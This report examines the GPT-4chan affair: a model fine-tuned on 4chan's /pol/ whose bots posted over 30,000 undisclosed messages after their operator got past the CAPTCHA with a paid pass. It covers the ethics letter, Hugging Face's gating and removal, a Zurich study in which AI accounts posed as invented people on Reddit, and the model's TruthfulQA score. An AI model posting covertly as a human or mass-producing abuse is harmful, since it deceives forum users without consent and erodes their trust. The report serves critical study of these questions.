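# GPT-4chan and the Removal of Harmful Fine-Tuned Models from Hugging Face

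## How GPT-4chan was built and what its bots did

GPT-4chan is a language model that writes like users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous message site 4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built it and presented it on 3 June 2022 in a video subtitled "This is the worst AI ever". He had already used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages on /pol/ over several days, without telling the board's users that a machine was writing them. He released the model with the video, and anyone could download it from the website of the company Hugging Face. The company restricted access within days and soon afterwards blocked it entirely. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning the bots. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described most of these events during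 the controversy in *Lessons from the GPT-4chan Controversy*, an essay for The Gradient (2022).

### Language models, weights and hubs

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to follow a stretch of text. Kurenkov compares it to autocomplete. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until there is a sentence or a page. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. GPT-4chan has about six billion of them.

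Training sets those numbers. A computer works through a large body of text and at each point shifts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Formally, it reduces the sum of −log p(next fragment | preceding text) over the whole body of text. The sum includes nothing else, so training favors a courteous reply and an obscene one equally if they are equally typical of the data.

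Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. The model already has grammar and general knowledge, and the new data shift its style or skills in one direction. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what training from scratch does, which is why one person could build GPT-4chan.

That person does need the weights, though. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model, or fine-tune it again, without asking its maker. OpenAI had kept the weights of GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, private and let outsiders use the model only through its own service. Kathryn Cramer, a University of Vermont graduate student who became one of Kilcher's critics, said in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) that GPT-3's guardrails would have prevented a project like this one, and that Kilcher therefore had to use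 an open model.

People mostly share open models on model hubs, websites where users upload models for others to download or try. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat these hubs as a new kind of platform for user-generated content, related to code-sharing sites such as GitHub but with added tools for running what users upload. Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016, first worked on chatbots. By the early 2020s it ran the hub that researchers and companies used most. Each model there has its own page with documentation called a model card, where the uploader states what data went into the model, what it is for and where it fails.

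### From GPT-J to GPT-4chan

Kilcher started from GPT-J, a model with six billion weights from EleutherAI, a group that builds language models and releases them for free. EleutherAI had trained GPT-J on the Pile, a large collection of public text. NVIDIA's documentation page *GPT-J* describes it as one of the earliest large models with open weights.

The data were public too. Papasavva and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, had published an archive of /pol/ covering June 2016 to November 2019, with over 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts. 4chan deletes its threads for good after a while, so the archive preserved material that researchers could not otherwise get, and its compilers added labels such as a toxicity score for each post. They meant it for the study of the board. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, observes that the suppliers of the model and of both datasets,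 all of whom had hoped that open resources would lead to more research, had in a sense got what they asked for. (Vee's essay at one point gives the size of the archive as 3.5 million posts, apparently a confusion with its three and a half years.)

According to Kilcher's model card, *GPT-4chan*, he followed the published guide to fine-tuning GPT-J and trained for one epoch (a single pass over the data). Kurenkov, who read the messages about the project on Kilcher's public Discord server, says development took roughly three months.

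Papasavva and colleagues had stored each thread as one record, with the number of every post and the replies in order. Kilcher kept that structure in the training text, as The Next Web reported in its summary of the video. It is visible in a sample that a user pasted under Kilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*. In the sample, a row of dashes marks the start of a post, followed by the post's own number, the number of the post it answers, and the text. A model trained on such records learns how conversations on the board go as well as how its users write. Given an open thread, it will most likely add a post that replies to a particular user, which is nearly all a bot needs to do.

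A single pass over a message board turned a general model into one that specialised in abuse, because the training rewards only accurate prediction of the next fragment of text, and on /pol/ that fragment is very often a slur, a taunt or a conspiracy theory. In the model card, Kilcher gave the intended use as reproducing text "according to the distribution of its input data". In the video, he called the model "good, in a terrible sense". People who tried his demonstration got abusive replies. One Reddit user typed "hi" and received a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans.

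GPT-J's original training still affects the model's output. Another user on the same page prompted it with "The meaning of life" and got a mild paragraph about happiness and fulfilment, which puzzled him until somebody pointed out that the model was built on GPT-J. The user's settings also affect how typical the output is. Kilcher recommended a "temperature" of 0.8, which shifts the choice somewhat towards likelier fragments of text, and a cut-off that discards the unlikely ones.

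Kilcher also said that the model could talk coherently about events that happened long after the archive ended. When a bot replied in a live thread, it presumably passed the thread to the model as its prompt, which would have included news of those events.

### The bots on /pol/

Kilcher got the idea for the bots from Elon Musk's dispute with Twitter over its estimate that bots made up about 5% of its accounts. Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked* recounts that he began to wonder how much of online discussion was automated. 4chan tries to keep bots out with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a person must solve before posting. Kilcher got around it by buying 4chan's $20 pass, which removes the puzzle and lets the buyer post through proxy servers that hide where a connection comes from.

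/pol/ shows a country flag beside each post, based on the poster's internet address. Kilcher routed his traffic so that it appeared to come from the Seychelles, and users soon began calling the prolific new poster "seychelles anon", as described in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022). The posts did not disclose that a program had written them.

Press accounts garble the numbers, though The Next Web follows the video most closely. The first bot ran for 48 hours. Nine more ran beside it during the second 24 hours, and most users did not notice them. The bots posted over 15,000 replies that day, by Kilcher's count more than 10% of everything posted on the board. He then switched them off, made some changes and ran them for another day. In total, the bots made over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

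Other versions depart from this in ways that are easy to trace:

- The Next Web itself prints the one-day figure as "15,00". Vice, quoting the same video, has 15,000.
- Input gives about 1,500 posts, which looks like a dropped zero but is a different quantity, the output of the first bot in its first 24 hours.
- Vice speaks of nine bots and so leaves out the first.
- Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, attaches the 10% to all 30,000 posts, whereas Kilcher claimed it for one day.

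The corrected figures, which are Kilcher's own count, are consistent with each other. Ten bots at 1,500 posts each make 15,000 a day, and one day with a single bot plus two days with ten comes to about 31,500. The share of the board's posts is also plausible. Papasavva and colleagues found an average of about 112,300 posts a day in the years they covered, and The Next Web puts the 2022 traffic at around 150,000 a day, so 15,000 posts would be 13% of the first figure and 10% of the second.

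Users quickly noticed that something was off but disagreed about what it was. Fifteen hundred posts a day is about one a minute, around the clock, across the whole board. Some users opened threads to discuss it. Some thought the poster was a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a whole team of them. One user reasoned that the volume "doesn't add up to a single anon". According to Input, another took the poster for a real person because it had talked about its "wife".

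Users identified the bots by their empty replies, which resulted from a quirk of the training data. People on /pol/ often reply with a picture and no words. The archive left out the pictures, so these replies appear in it as empty posts, and about 2.3% of its posts have no text. The model therefore learned to produce an empty reply now and then. If it did so at the same rate as the humans, about 700 of its 30,000 posts would have been completely blank, since the bots could not post images.

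Mellor reports that users went on accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had stopped running his, and Kilcher noted with some satisfaction that "Seychelles" had become slang on the board. Kurenkov adds that even the users who had worked out that they were dealing with a bot did not bring up the concept of a language model. This was in the late spring of 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released.

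### What Kilcher published and what he kept

With the video, Kilcher released nearly everything that another person would need to run the model:

- the weights, on Hugging Face, in a full-precision version and a smaller half-precision one;
- the code for running the model on a server;
- a website, gpt-4chan.com, where visitors could type a prompt and read the model's continuation;
- results from a standard set of language-model tests, among them a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids repeating common false beliefs, of which he made much;
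- a model card.

The model card is more cautious than the video's tone suggests. Kilcher warned in it that the model would very likely produce racist, sexist, homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic text, and that nobody should take its output as correct. He proposed using the model to study anonymous political forums and to detect toxic language. If GPT-4chan gives a sentence a much higher probability than plain GPT-J does, the sentence probably reads like /pol/, so the gap between the two probabilities could serve as a toxicity score. He said first experiments with this method looked promising. He also "strongly" advised, after his own bots had stopped running, against using the model in any real-world environment unless its behaviour was well understood and there were explicit, strict limits on the scope, impact and duration of its use.

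Anyone could download the model's weights, but Kilcher did not publish the bots' code or the log of their exchanges with 4chan users. The code got past 4chan's defences and did the posting, and he described it to The Verge as "engineering-wise the hard part". He offered the log to AI researchers who contacted him.

In this report, "deployment" means running the bots on /pol/, and "release" means publishing the weights. Kilcher made the same distinction within days in *Decision to Post*, the discussion that Cramer opened (as KCramer) on the model's Hugging Face page. Cramer had asked why anyone would let the model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Kilcher replied that he used the hub only to store the model and show its card, and that the experiment on 4chan should be discussed elsewhere. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, also distinguished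 the deployment from the release, and objected to both. She saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model; her main concern in that discussion was that anyone could obtain it.

The bots' deployment and the model's release differed in who bore the risk and who could stop it. The bots reached people reading one board over a few days, and the man running them could end the deployment by switching off his programs, which he did. The release let strangers use the model for any purpose, for as long as they kept the file. Several people defended one act without defending the other. But Oakden-Rayner's case for restricting the weights rested partly on the bots. She argued that the danger of automated abuse was hard to dismiss as hypothetical when the model's own author had just carried out the experiment.

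## The dispute over the bots: the researchers' letter and Kilcher's defence

### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher defended the deployment mainly on the grounds that it took place on /pol/. He told The Verge that people there fully expect both bots and "very bad language", and that his bots' only effect on them was to make them wonder why somebody from the Seychelles was posting incoherent remarks in every thread. Vee thinks AI ethicists had good reason to worry about the model, but writes that the board's users deserve little sympathy for having their own language repeated back to them.

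He also called the project a prank. A university researcher might have needed permission for it, but he was a YouTuber making a video. When critics spoke of harm, he asked for an example. According to Mellor, he complained on Twitter that he had twice asked Oakden-Rayner for "an actual, concrete instance" and that she had ignored him. In the Hugging Face discussion that KCramer opened, he asked more narrowly about harm from the model being available.

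Other people defended the project because it raised awareness. Kurenkov, in The Gradient, quotes one person who told Kilcher that his work would help people understand "the situation we're in", and another who was glad because "the conversation should happen". Kurenkov found that users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum mostly responded well, while those on Hugging Face and the forum LessWrong were mostly critical. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, took no side on the ethics. But The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, quotes him as saying that Kilcher had shown how easily people can make these models do unpleasant things.

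The awareness argument justifies building the model better than it justifies deploying the bots. Kilcher could have shown how easy such a model is to build by building it and reading out its output. Deploying the bots also showed that many people on a busy forum would take the output for human writing, which was worth knowing in the spring of 2022.

Kilcher's claim about what /pol/ users expect also does not show that 4chan allowed bots, because a site can be full of bots and still forbid them. He had to pay to get past 4chan's CAPTCHA, and he later tweeted that the site had blocked him. His claim that users were merely puzzled rests on his own reading of the threads.

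Kilcher told The Verge that he would mostly fault his own decision to start the project at all, since he could have spent the time on something equally influential that did more good.

### The critics' case

Oakden-Rayner regarded the deployment as an experiment on people. Her field, medicine, has strict rules about such experiments because of its history of harming people, often powerless ones, who had never agreed to take part. In a tweet that Mellor quotes, she presented Kilcher's project as a mock research proposal. A bot would write 30,000 discriminatory comments on a public forum "to see what happens". The forum's users would include many minors and many members of the groups under attack, and the researchers would not inform anyone or ask for consent. She said no ethics board would approve it. On the Hugging Face page, she added that sites like 4chan carry a known risk of radicalisation,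 which makes it worse to expose teenagers to such material.

This argument does not depend on showing that anyone was harmed. Under research ethics, experimenters must show beforehand that the risk is acceptable, so Kilcher was wrong to put the burden of proof on his critics by asking for a concrete harm. But how serious the breach was depends on facts that are unclear. Oakden-Rayner gave no figure for the teenagers on the board, and it is not obvious how much the bots added to what those teenagers were already reading.

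Several researchers answered that the harm builds up. Anna Rogers, who works on language models, compared it to passive smoking. Jonathan Mannhart compared Kilcher to a polluter who demands proof that his smoke caused a particular case of lung cancer. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had clearly strengthened the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody "over the edge".

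The analogies explain why the lack of a known victim proves little, but they don't establish that there was harm. We know that smoke causes cancer because epidemiologists have compared people who breathe it with people who don't, and nobody made such a comparison for readers of /pol/. The extra exposure was also smaller than the total of 30,000 posts suggests. By Kilcher's count, the bots wrote slightly more than a tenth of the board's posts on a busy day. Someone who read a hundred posts would have seen about ten by bots in place of ten by people, and the bots' posts imitated those that people wrote.

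Ring's argument is stronger for the users the bots answered. They got replies they would not otherwise have had, which gave them some reason to think another person on the board cared about what they had written.

Kurenkov's verdict was milder. He accepted that 4chan is full of bots, that Kilcher made the project for YouTube and that the board's users post the same vile things anyway. But he thought the bots had reinforced the board's culture, perhaps only slightly but not negligibly, and he called Kilcher's actions harmful and unethical "to some extent". In his view, it is wrong to do even slight harm for entertainment or controversy. His judgement seems about right on the evidence, and it is based mainly on how little benefit the project had to offset the harm.

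After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages from humans, not the bots. Kilcher condemned the messages, which were the most visible harm to an identifiable person.

### The letter

On 21 June 2022, Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, and many students and engineers. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind among the signatories' employers. Kurenkov and Ring also signed, as did Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the researchers who had compiled the /pol/ archive on which Kilcher trained the model.

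The signatories argued that large language models can do significant harm and that, although the AI community has no agreed norms for developing and deploying them, its members must condemn clearly irresponsible practices. They considered Kilcher's deployment of the bot one such practice because of the nature of the board, which they linked to white-supremacist violence such as the mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. They also objected that Kilcher had posted deceptively, without identifying the author as a bot, and then called it a prank. They concluded that his decision to deploy the bot "does not meet any test of reasonableness" and that his actions deserve censure.

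The signatories did not object to training a model on toxic text as such, and could imagine a reasonable case for it, such as detecting and understanding toxicity online or general analysis. Papasavva and Zannettou could therefore sign without disowning their dataset, which they had published for that kind of work. Liang made the same distinction when he announced the statement on Twitter.

The statement's title and verdict are about the deployment, but many readers missed this. AI Business reported that the researchers were condemning the creation of the model, and Vee describes the statement as a censure of its release. One sentence suggests Vee's reading, because it applies Kilcher's "prank" remark to the release of "the most horrible model on the internet". The signatories did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model, which the company had already blocked, and they proposed no rules for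 model hubs.

They also left out most of Oakden-Rayner's argument. The statement does not mention consent, teenagers or experiments on human subjects, and it does not claim that any reader of /pol/ was harmed. It objects to the deception and the lack of a good reason for it. Kilcher's demand for a concrete harm therefore largely fails to address the objection, but the objection depends heavily on a "test of reasonableness" that nobody defined. The Algorithmic Bridge, which was highly critical of the release, suggested that Kilcher could have defended posting a limited number of outputs on 4chan as part of a rigorous experiment. By that standard, what he did would still fail, though a smaller and better planned deployment might pass.

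The published objections were more about who was condemning Kilcher than about the verdict itself. Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the model's "unrestricted deployment". But according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he said that condemning a single independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil and practical ways to respond. The magazine printed no reply from Liang or Reich. Tran has a point about the imbalance, since hundreds of people from the field's leading institutions were condemning one man. But Kilcher was not obscure. His video had about 143,000 views by the time Kurenkov wrote, and Kurenkov's main regret was that someone who shapes so many people's view of AI had spent months on this project.

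Vee asked whether there is an "AI community" at all. As she saw it, a few hundred credentialed researchers were addressing thousands, perhaps millions, of enthusiasts who work with free tools and answer to no institution. She also asked whether the people who supplied the tools and data deserved censure too. The signatories had conceded that norms were missing, and public condemnation is one way to start creating them. It works best on people who care what the signatories think, and two weeks earlier Kilcher had tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, or tricked them with a practical joke.

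### Whether research ethics bind a YouTuber

Kilcher was formally right that no ethics committee had authority over the bots, since these committees belong to universities and other institutions and he had built the bots outside any of them. The label "prank" is harder to accept. Kurenkov found in the project's Discord messages that Kilcher had first planned to write a paper on the bots as a kind of Turing test, which examines whether people can tell a machine from a human. He later gave up the paper. On Hugging Face, he also called the deployment "the experiment".

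It would be odd if people on /pol/ lost their claim to be asked for consent because Kilcher decided not to publish. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that taking part in a study is a service to others, so participants must know about the risks even when those are low. The users of /pol/ did Kilcher a similar service for a video. Still, pranksters and undercover reporters often deceive people without asking an ethics committee, and most of us judge them by the risks and purpose of the deception. By that standard, the lack of committee review doesn't settle whether Kilcher acted wrongly.

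A later study partly tested Oakden-Rayner's prediction that no board would pass such an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the design in *How Far Did They Go?*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model chose one, and the system posted it after a random delay. For some replies, a further model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that became public and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person. The invented characters included a rape victim and a Black man opposed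 to Black Lives Matter.

The study had an approval number from the university's ethics committee. But in *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reported that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. According to a news report by Vivian Ho (2025), the committee had also advised them to inform participants and follow the platform's rules, but they did neither. The university told 404 Media that such assessments are recommendations without legal force (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

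The researchers informed the moderators only after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and the insights important. The researchers then voluntarily decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

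So a committee did approve a covert experiment with bots, and Oakden-Rayner's "never" is too strong if it covers every such experiment, though it probably holds for Kilcher's. The Zurich team chose a forum where people ask for counterarguments, and said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. Kilcher's bots posted about twenty times as many messages in a few days, many of them abusive, and Cramer's first complaint was that nobody had filtered them. Kilcher's choice of forum is easier to defend in one respect, because the moderators of r/changemyview call it "a decidedly human space" and nobody would describe /pol/ that way.

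The Zurich case also weakens the contrast between a university, where rules apply, and YouTube, where they don't. The committee's advice did not stop the researchers, and the penalties came afterwards, much as the letter about Kilcher came after his bots had posted.

Some of the criticism in 2025 was about damage to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the community could do its work if they didn't. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that researchers may need to consult communities as well as individuals. Trust was also affected on /pol/, where users kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had stopped. This effect went beyond puzzlement about the Seychelles, though there was less trust to lose on a board where users were already looking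 out for government agents.

### Whether covert machine text affects readers

Nobody measured whether the bots changed anyone's views, and the Zurich experiment is little help in judging whether they did. Users credited its accounts with changing their minds, but Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the researchers for not controlling for trolls, deleted posts or other bots.

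Better controlled studies show that AI text written to persuade often succeeds, at least briefly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points, but only 1.9 points remained months later. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment with single written messages, which are closer to forum posts. They moved Americans' views on policy by almost 10 points, whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert. If that carries over to forums, hiding that a bot wrote them did little to make Kilcher's posts more convincing, and the case against hiding it would have to rest on consent and trust.

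Persuasion seems to be much weaker when people have not sought it out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

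This favours Kilcher, since his bots ran for only a few days and had no programme of persuasion. But it is only indirect evidence about a forum. People who use a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, and the experimenters hid only its purpose. On /pol/, the bots' posts looked like other people's opinions, and anyone could read them. The chatbot also argued against what its users believed, whereas Kilcher's bots mostly repeated what the board already believed. Ring worried that they would harden those beliefs, and a mild shift on economic policy is a poor guide to whether they would. The unpublished log of the bots' exchanges would at least show how people replied to them.

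## The dispute over publishing the model: restriction, removal and what they achieved

Kilcher had switched off the bots by the time he released his video, and critics could do little about them except condemn him. But people were still downloading the model, so Hugging Face had to decide what to do about it.

### From upload to removal

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before uploading the model. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, confirmed this in a tweet that Kurenkov quotes in The Gradient. The company was building a feature that would make users identify themselves or accept terms before downloading a model, but the feature was not ready. Tunstall wrote that the company "probably should have asked him to delay the release".

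Hugging Face also had no content policy that covered the case and, as Gorwa and Veale point out, nothing like the trust-and-safety departments of the large social networks. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, settled the matter publicly on 6 June, writing in the discussion KCramer had opened that the company had debated the model at length and would leave it up on two conditions. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model and about /pol/, and the inference widget, which let users try the model in the browser, had to be off.

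Delangue thought it was useful for the field to see what a model trained on such data could do and how it compared with GPT-3. He also thought the TruthfulQA score had exposed limits in existing tests. He hoped the model would help researchers study places like 4chan, whose text sometimes ends up in the training data of ordinary language models.

In the same post, Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that if Kilcher had asked about the bots, the company would probably have tried to talk him out of using them. Kilcher had asked about uploading the model, but Mellor quotes the remark just after reporting that Delangue "pulled the plug" on the model, so a reader could easily conclude that Kilcher had uploaded it without asking.

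Several users replied that switching off the widget dealt with the smaller risk. A widget gives visitors one reply at a time, but anyone with the weights can generate tens of thousands of posts, as Kilcher had just done. One user, smurtis, suggested disabling this and other high-risk models until gating was ready, even if the company could not apply the policy consistently at first. João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, wanted the weights removed before "bad actors" could use them to automate harassment. The users were right about the widget, since turning it off mostly inconveniences the curious and somebody planning large-scale abuse would not have relied on it.

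Hugging Face's engineers in Paris then rushed out a first version of gating, and Delangue announced on 7 June that it was live. The check was probably light, since one user who wanted to experiment with the model mentioned clicking "the gating button" and complained only that the files still would not load.

Soon afterwards the company disabled the model altogether, probably between 7 and 10 June. The best clue to the date is a comment that Gorwa and Veale cite as a complaint about the block. Its web address contains an identifier that begins with a timestamp from the early hours of 10 June UTC. The same method gives the right dates for two other comments in the controversy. Mellor's article also appeared on 10 June, but its phrase "pulled the plug" may refer to the gate.

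The notice on the page began "Access to this model has been disabled". It went on to state that, given the model's research scope, intentionally using it to generate harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited" counted as misuse, and it gave hate speech, spam, fake news, harassment and defamation as examples. This reads more like a condition for using the model than a reason for blocking it. Taken literally, the wording would not cover someone who emailed the output or posted it on a site that allows bots.

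The company gave a clearer reason later, apparently still in June. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Hugging Face would keep the block because it had looked for a licence or form of gating that could ensure the model was used only for research, and had not found one. The ykilcher model page still carried the misuse notice in September 2025, with an invitation to discuss "potential next steps". Kilcher's Hugging Face profile, *Yannic Kilcher*, still listed the page in November 2026.

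### Open access, a registry or removal

Kilcher wanted the model to stay open, and challenged his critics to show what it made possible that other free tools did not. Some users agreed with him on principle. One wrote that "a model is a tool", according to Gorwa and Veale, and a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that he alone would be responsible if he used GPT-4chan to hurt somebody. That argument seems to overlook that two people can share responsibility for a harm. We often blame someone who carelessly hands out a dangerous thing as well as the person who uses it.

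Oakden-Rayner proposed controlled access for GPT-4chan and any later model with the potential to do harm. In the discussion under KCramer's post, she pointed to the way medical researchers share sensitive data as an example to follow, citing a US archive of cancer images and MIMIC, a database of hospital patients' records. Applicants for such data register, describe their planned research and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. For MIMIC, they must also pass a course in human research ethics. Analytics India Magazine quotes a related call for Hugging Face, as the "model custodian", to set up an ethics review.

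The analogy is imperfect because medical registries mainly protect the patients whose records are in the files, while the danger from GPT-4chan was to people who might later receive its text. A registry would still have helped, because applicants would have given their names and made promises that somebody could hold them to. But Hugging Face had only a small staff to read applications. Many people who follow a machine-learning channel on YouTube also have no university to vouch for them, so a registry on the medical model would have excluded a good part of the hobbyist community that the hub exists to serve.

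Hugging Face's stated reason for keeping the block doesn't really answer Oakden-Rayner. No registry can ensure that people use a file only for research. Medical registries can't either, but they make misuse rarer and easier to punish. The better argument against a registry in June 2022 was that it came too late, because copies were already circulating and it would mostly have screened people honest enough to apply. But that is also a reason not to expect much from removal.

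Kurenkov points out in The Gradient that instead of uploading the weights publicly, Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for them, as he did for the log of his bots' conversations. This would have required no new feature from Hugging Face. Limiting access also had precedents. Users of ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated hate speech for training detectors, had to fill in a form stating their intentions, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. Tunstall's explanation that gating was not ready is therefore a weaker excuse for Kilcher than it might seem.

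### How much easier the model made abuse

Kilcher's strongest argument was that releasing the model did little marginal harm, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools. He asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm from the model's availability that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He added on Twitter that he had not released the bots' code, and that logins on most websites would block his method of automated posting. He conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here.

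The swear-word list is a poor comparison. A program that pastes in slurs cannot follow a conversation, whereas GPT-4chan's replies fitted their threads well enough that many people on /pol/ took the writer for a person. GPT-J is a much better comparison. It was free to download, like everything else Kilcher had started from, so a competent person could have rebuilt GPT-4chan without his help.

Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that Kilcher had made it less work for others to build a hate-speech bot, since he had already done every step except writing the bot itself. Even if that was the hardest step, Kurenkov argued, the others "are not at all trivial for many people". He compared Kilcher's demand for an example of harm to publishing a malware toolkit and announcing a few days later that nobody had been hurt yet.

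The release mattered most to people who can write a bot but do not know how to fine-tune a language model. It saved experts some time and computing costs, and it did little for people who can't program. Nobody knows how many people can write a bot but not fine-tune a model, or how many of them want to flood a forum with abuse. I expect the number who do is small but not zero, which is close to what Kilcher conceded.

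He also defended the release as useful for research, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that the model was so easy to rebuild that publishing it gave abusers nothing. Publishing it mainly saved researchers the same rebuilding work, so by that argument it gave them very little either. The critics face a milder version of the problem, since whatever makes the file dangerous also makes it convenient for people who study hate speech. But they can answer it with controlled access, which is meant to save researchers that work without also saving it for abusers.

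The restrictions came late, as most of the downloads evidently took place in the first four days or so. Gui wrote of over a thousand downloads before access was gated, a tweet of 7 June that Mellor reproduces gives 1,500, and Kurenkov gives a total of more than 1,400 before removal, so the figures don't quite agree. Kurenkov thought that academics intent on research "clearly" did not account for the downloads. He is probably right, given that the model came with a popular video, but many of the other downloaders were presumably just curious and didn't intend to abuse it.

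Several people also posted copies elsewhere and shared the links. Kilcher wrote in the ykilcher model card that he had nothing to do with these and asked anyone who tried them to "please be safe". Such copies are a drawback of removal, because a stranger's copy of a model file can contain malicious code. Determined people could still get the file, but disabling the model ended the most convenient way, which was to have a program fetch the weights from the hub by name. It also put on record that the largest hub would not host them.

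Neither Kurenkov, writing within days of the removal, nor Vee, writing in December 2022, describes anyone other than Kilcher using the model for abuse. This is weak evidence that no one else did, because an abusive post does not show which model generated it, and people who run bots on forums rarely publish an account of it the way Kilcher did.

### The TruthfulQA result

The most specific claim for the model's research value was that it scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. That result is real but has little to do with truthfulness, although Kilcher said in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

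TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs, and there are three common ways to score it. In MC1, the model chooses among several answers, only one of which is true, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. In MC2, several answers can be true, and the score is the share of its probability that the model assigns to the true ones. In the generation task, the model writes its own answer and a judge decides whether it is true.

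GPT-4chan scored 0.225 on MC1, where random guessing gets 0.226. For the largest version of GPT-3, HyperAI's *Truthfulqa* lists 0.21 on MC1, 0.33 on MC2, and 20.44% true answers on the generation task. GPT-J also scored below GPT-4chan on the multiple-choice test, and Kurenkov notes in The Gradient that all three models did worse than chance.

A model can do worse than chance because the test is full of tempting wrong answers. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. On some of them the model has picked up a popular misconception and always chooses it. On the others it has no idea and guesses, so it gets a quarter of them right. If fine-tuning makes it forget some of the misconceptions, its score changes like this:

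| | Misconception chosen | Guessed | Right by luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40 | 60 | 15 | 15% |
| After fine-tuning | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| All misconceptions forgotten | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The model's score has risen by two thirds even though it has learned no true facts. Kurenkov suggests that something like this happened to GPT-4chan, and that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have produced an even better result.

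The differences are also small. On the 817 questions, GPT-4chan scored less than one question away from chance and about a dozen questions above GPT-3. The standard error of such a score, which measures how much it would vary by luck with a different set of questions, is about 1.5 percentage points, roughly the size of the lead over GPT-3. Kilcher calls the improvement significant in the model card, but his table comparing the model with GPT-J labelled a difference significant if it merely exceeded the standard errors, while statisticians usually require about twice that.

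GPT-4chan also did better on the generation task, but there an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is a refusal, an expression of doubt or a true remark about something else. GPT-3 gave an informative answer 97.55% of the time and was usually wrong, so a model can easily score higher by giving off-topic answers. The judge was a version of GPT-3, and Kurenkov doubts that it was trained on much text like GPT-4chan's.

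Some people made the opposite mistake by comparing GPT-4chan's 0.225 with 0.37 for a small version of GPT-3. The 0.37 seems to be the share of truthful answers on the generation task, while 0.225 is an MC1 score, so the comparison does not show that the small GPT-3 was more truthful. A fairer comparison is with a model Anthropic had at the time, which scored 0.31 on MC1, well above chance.

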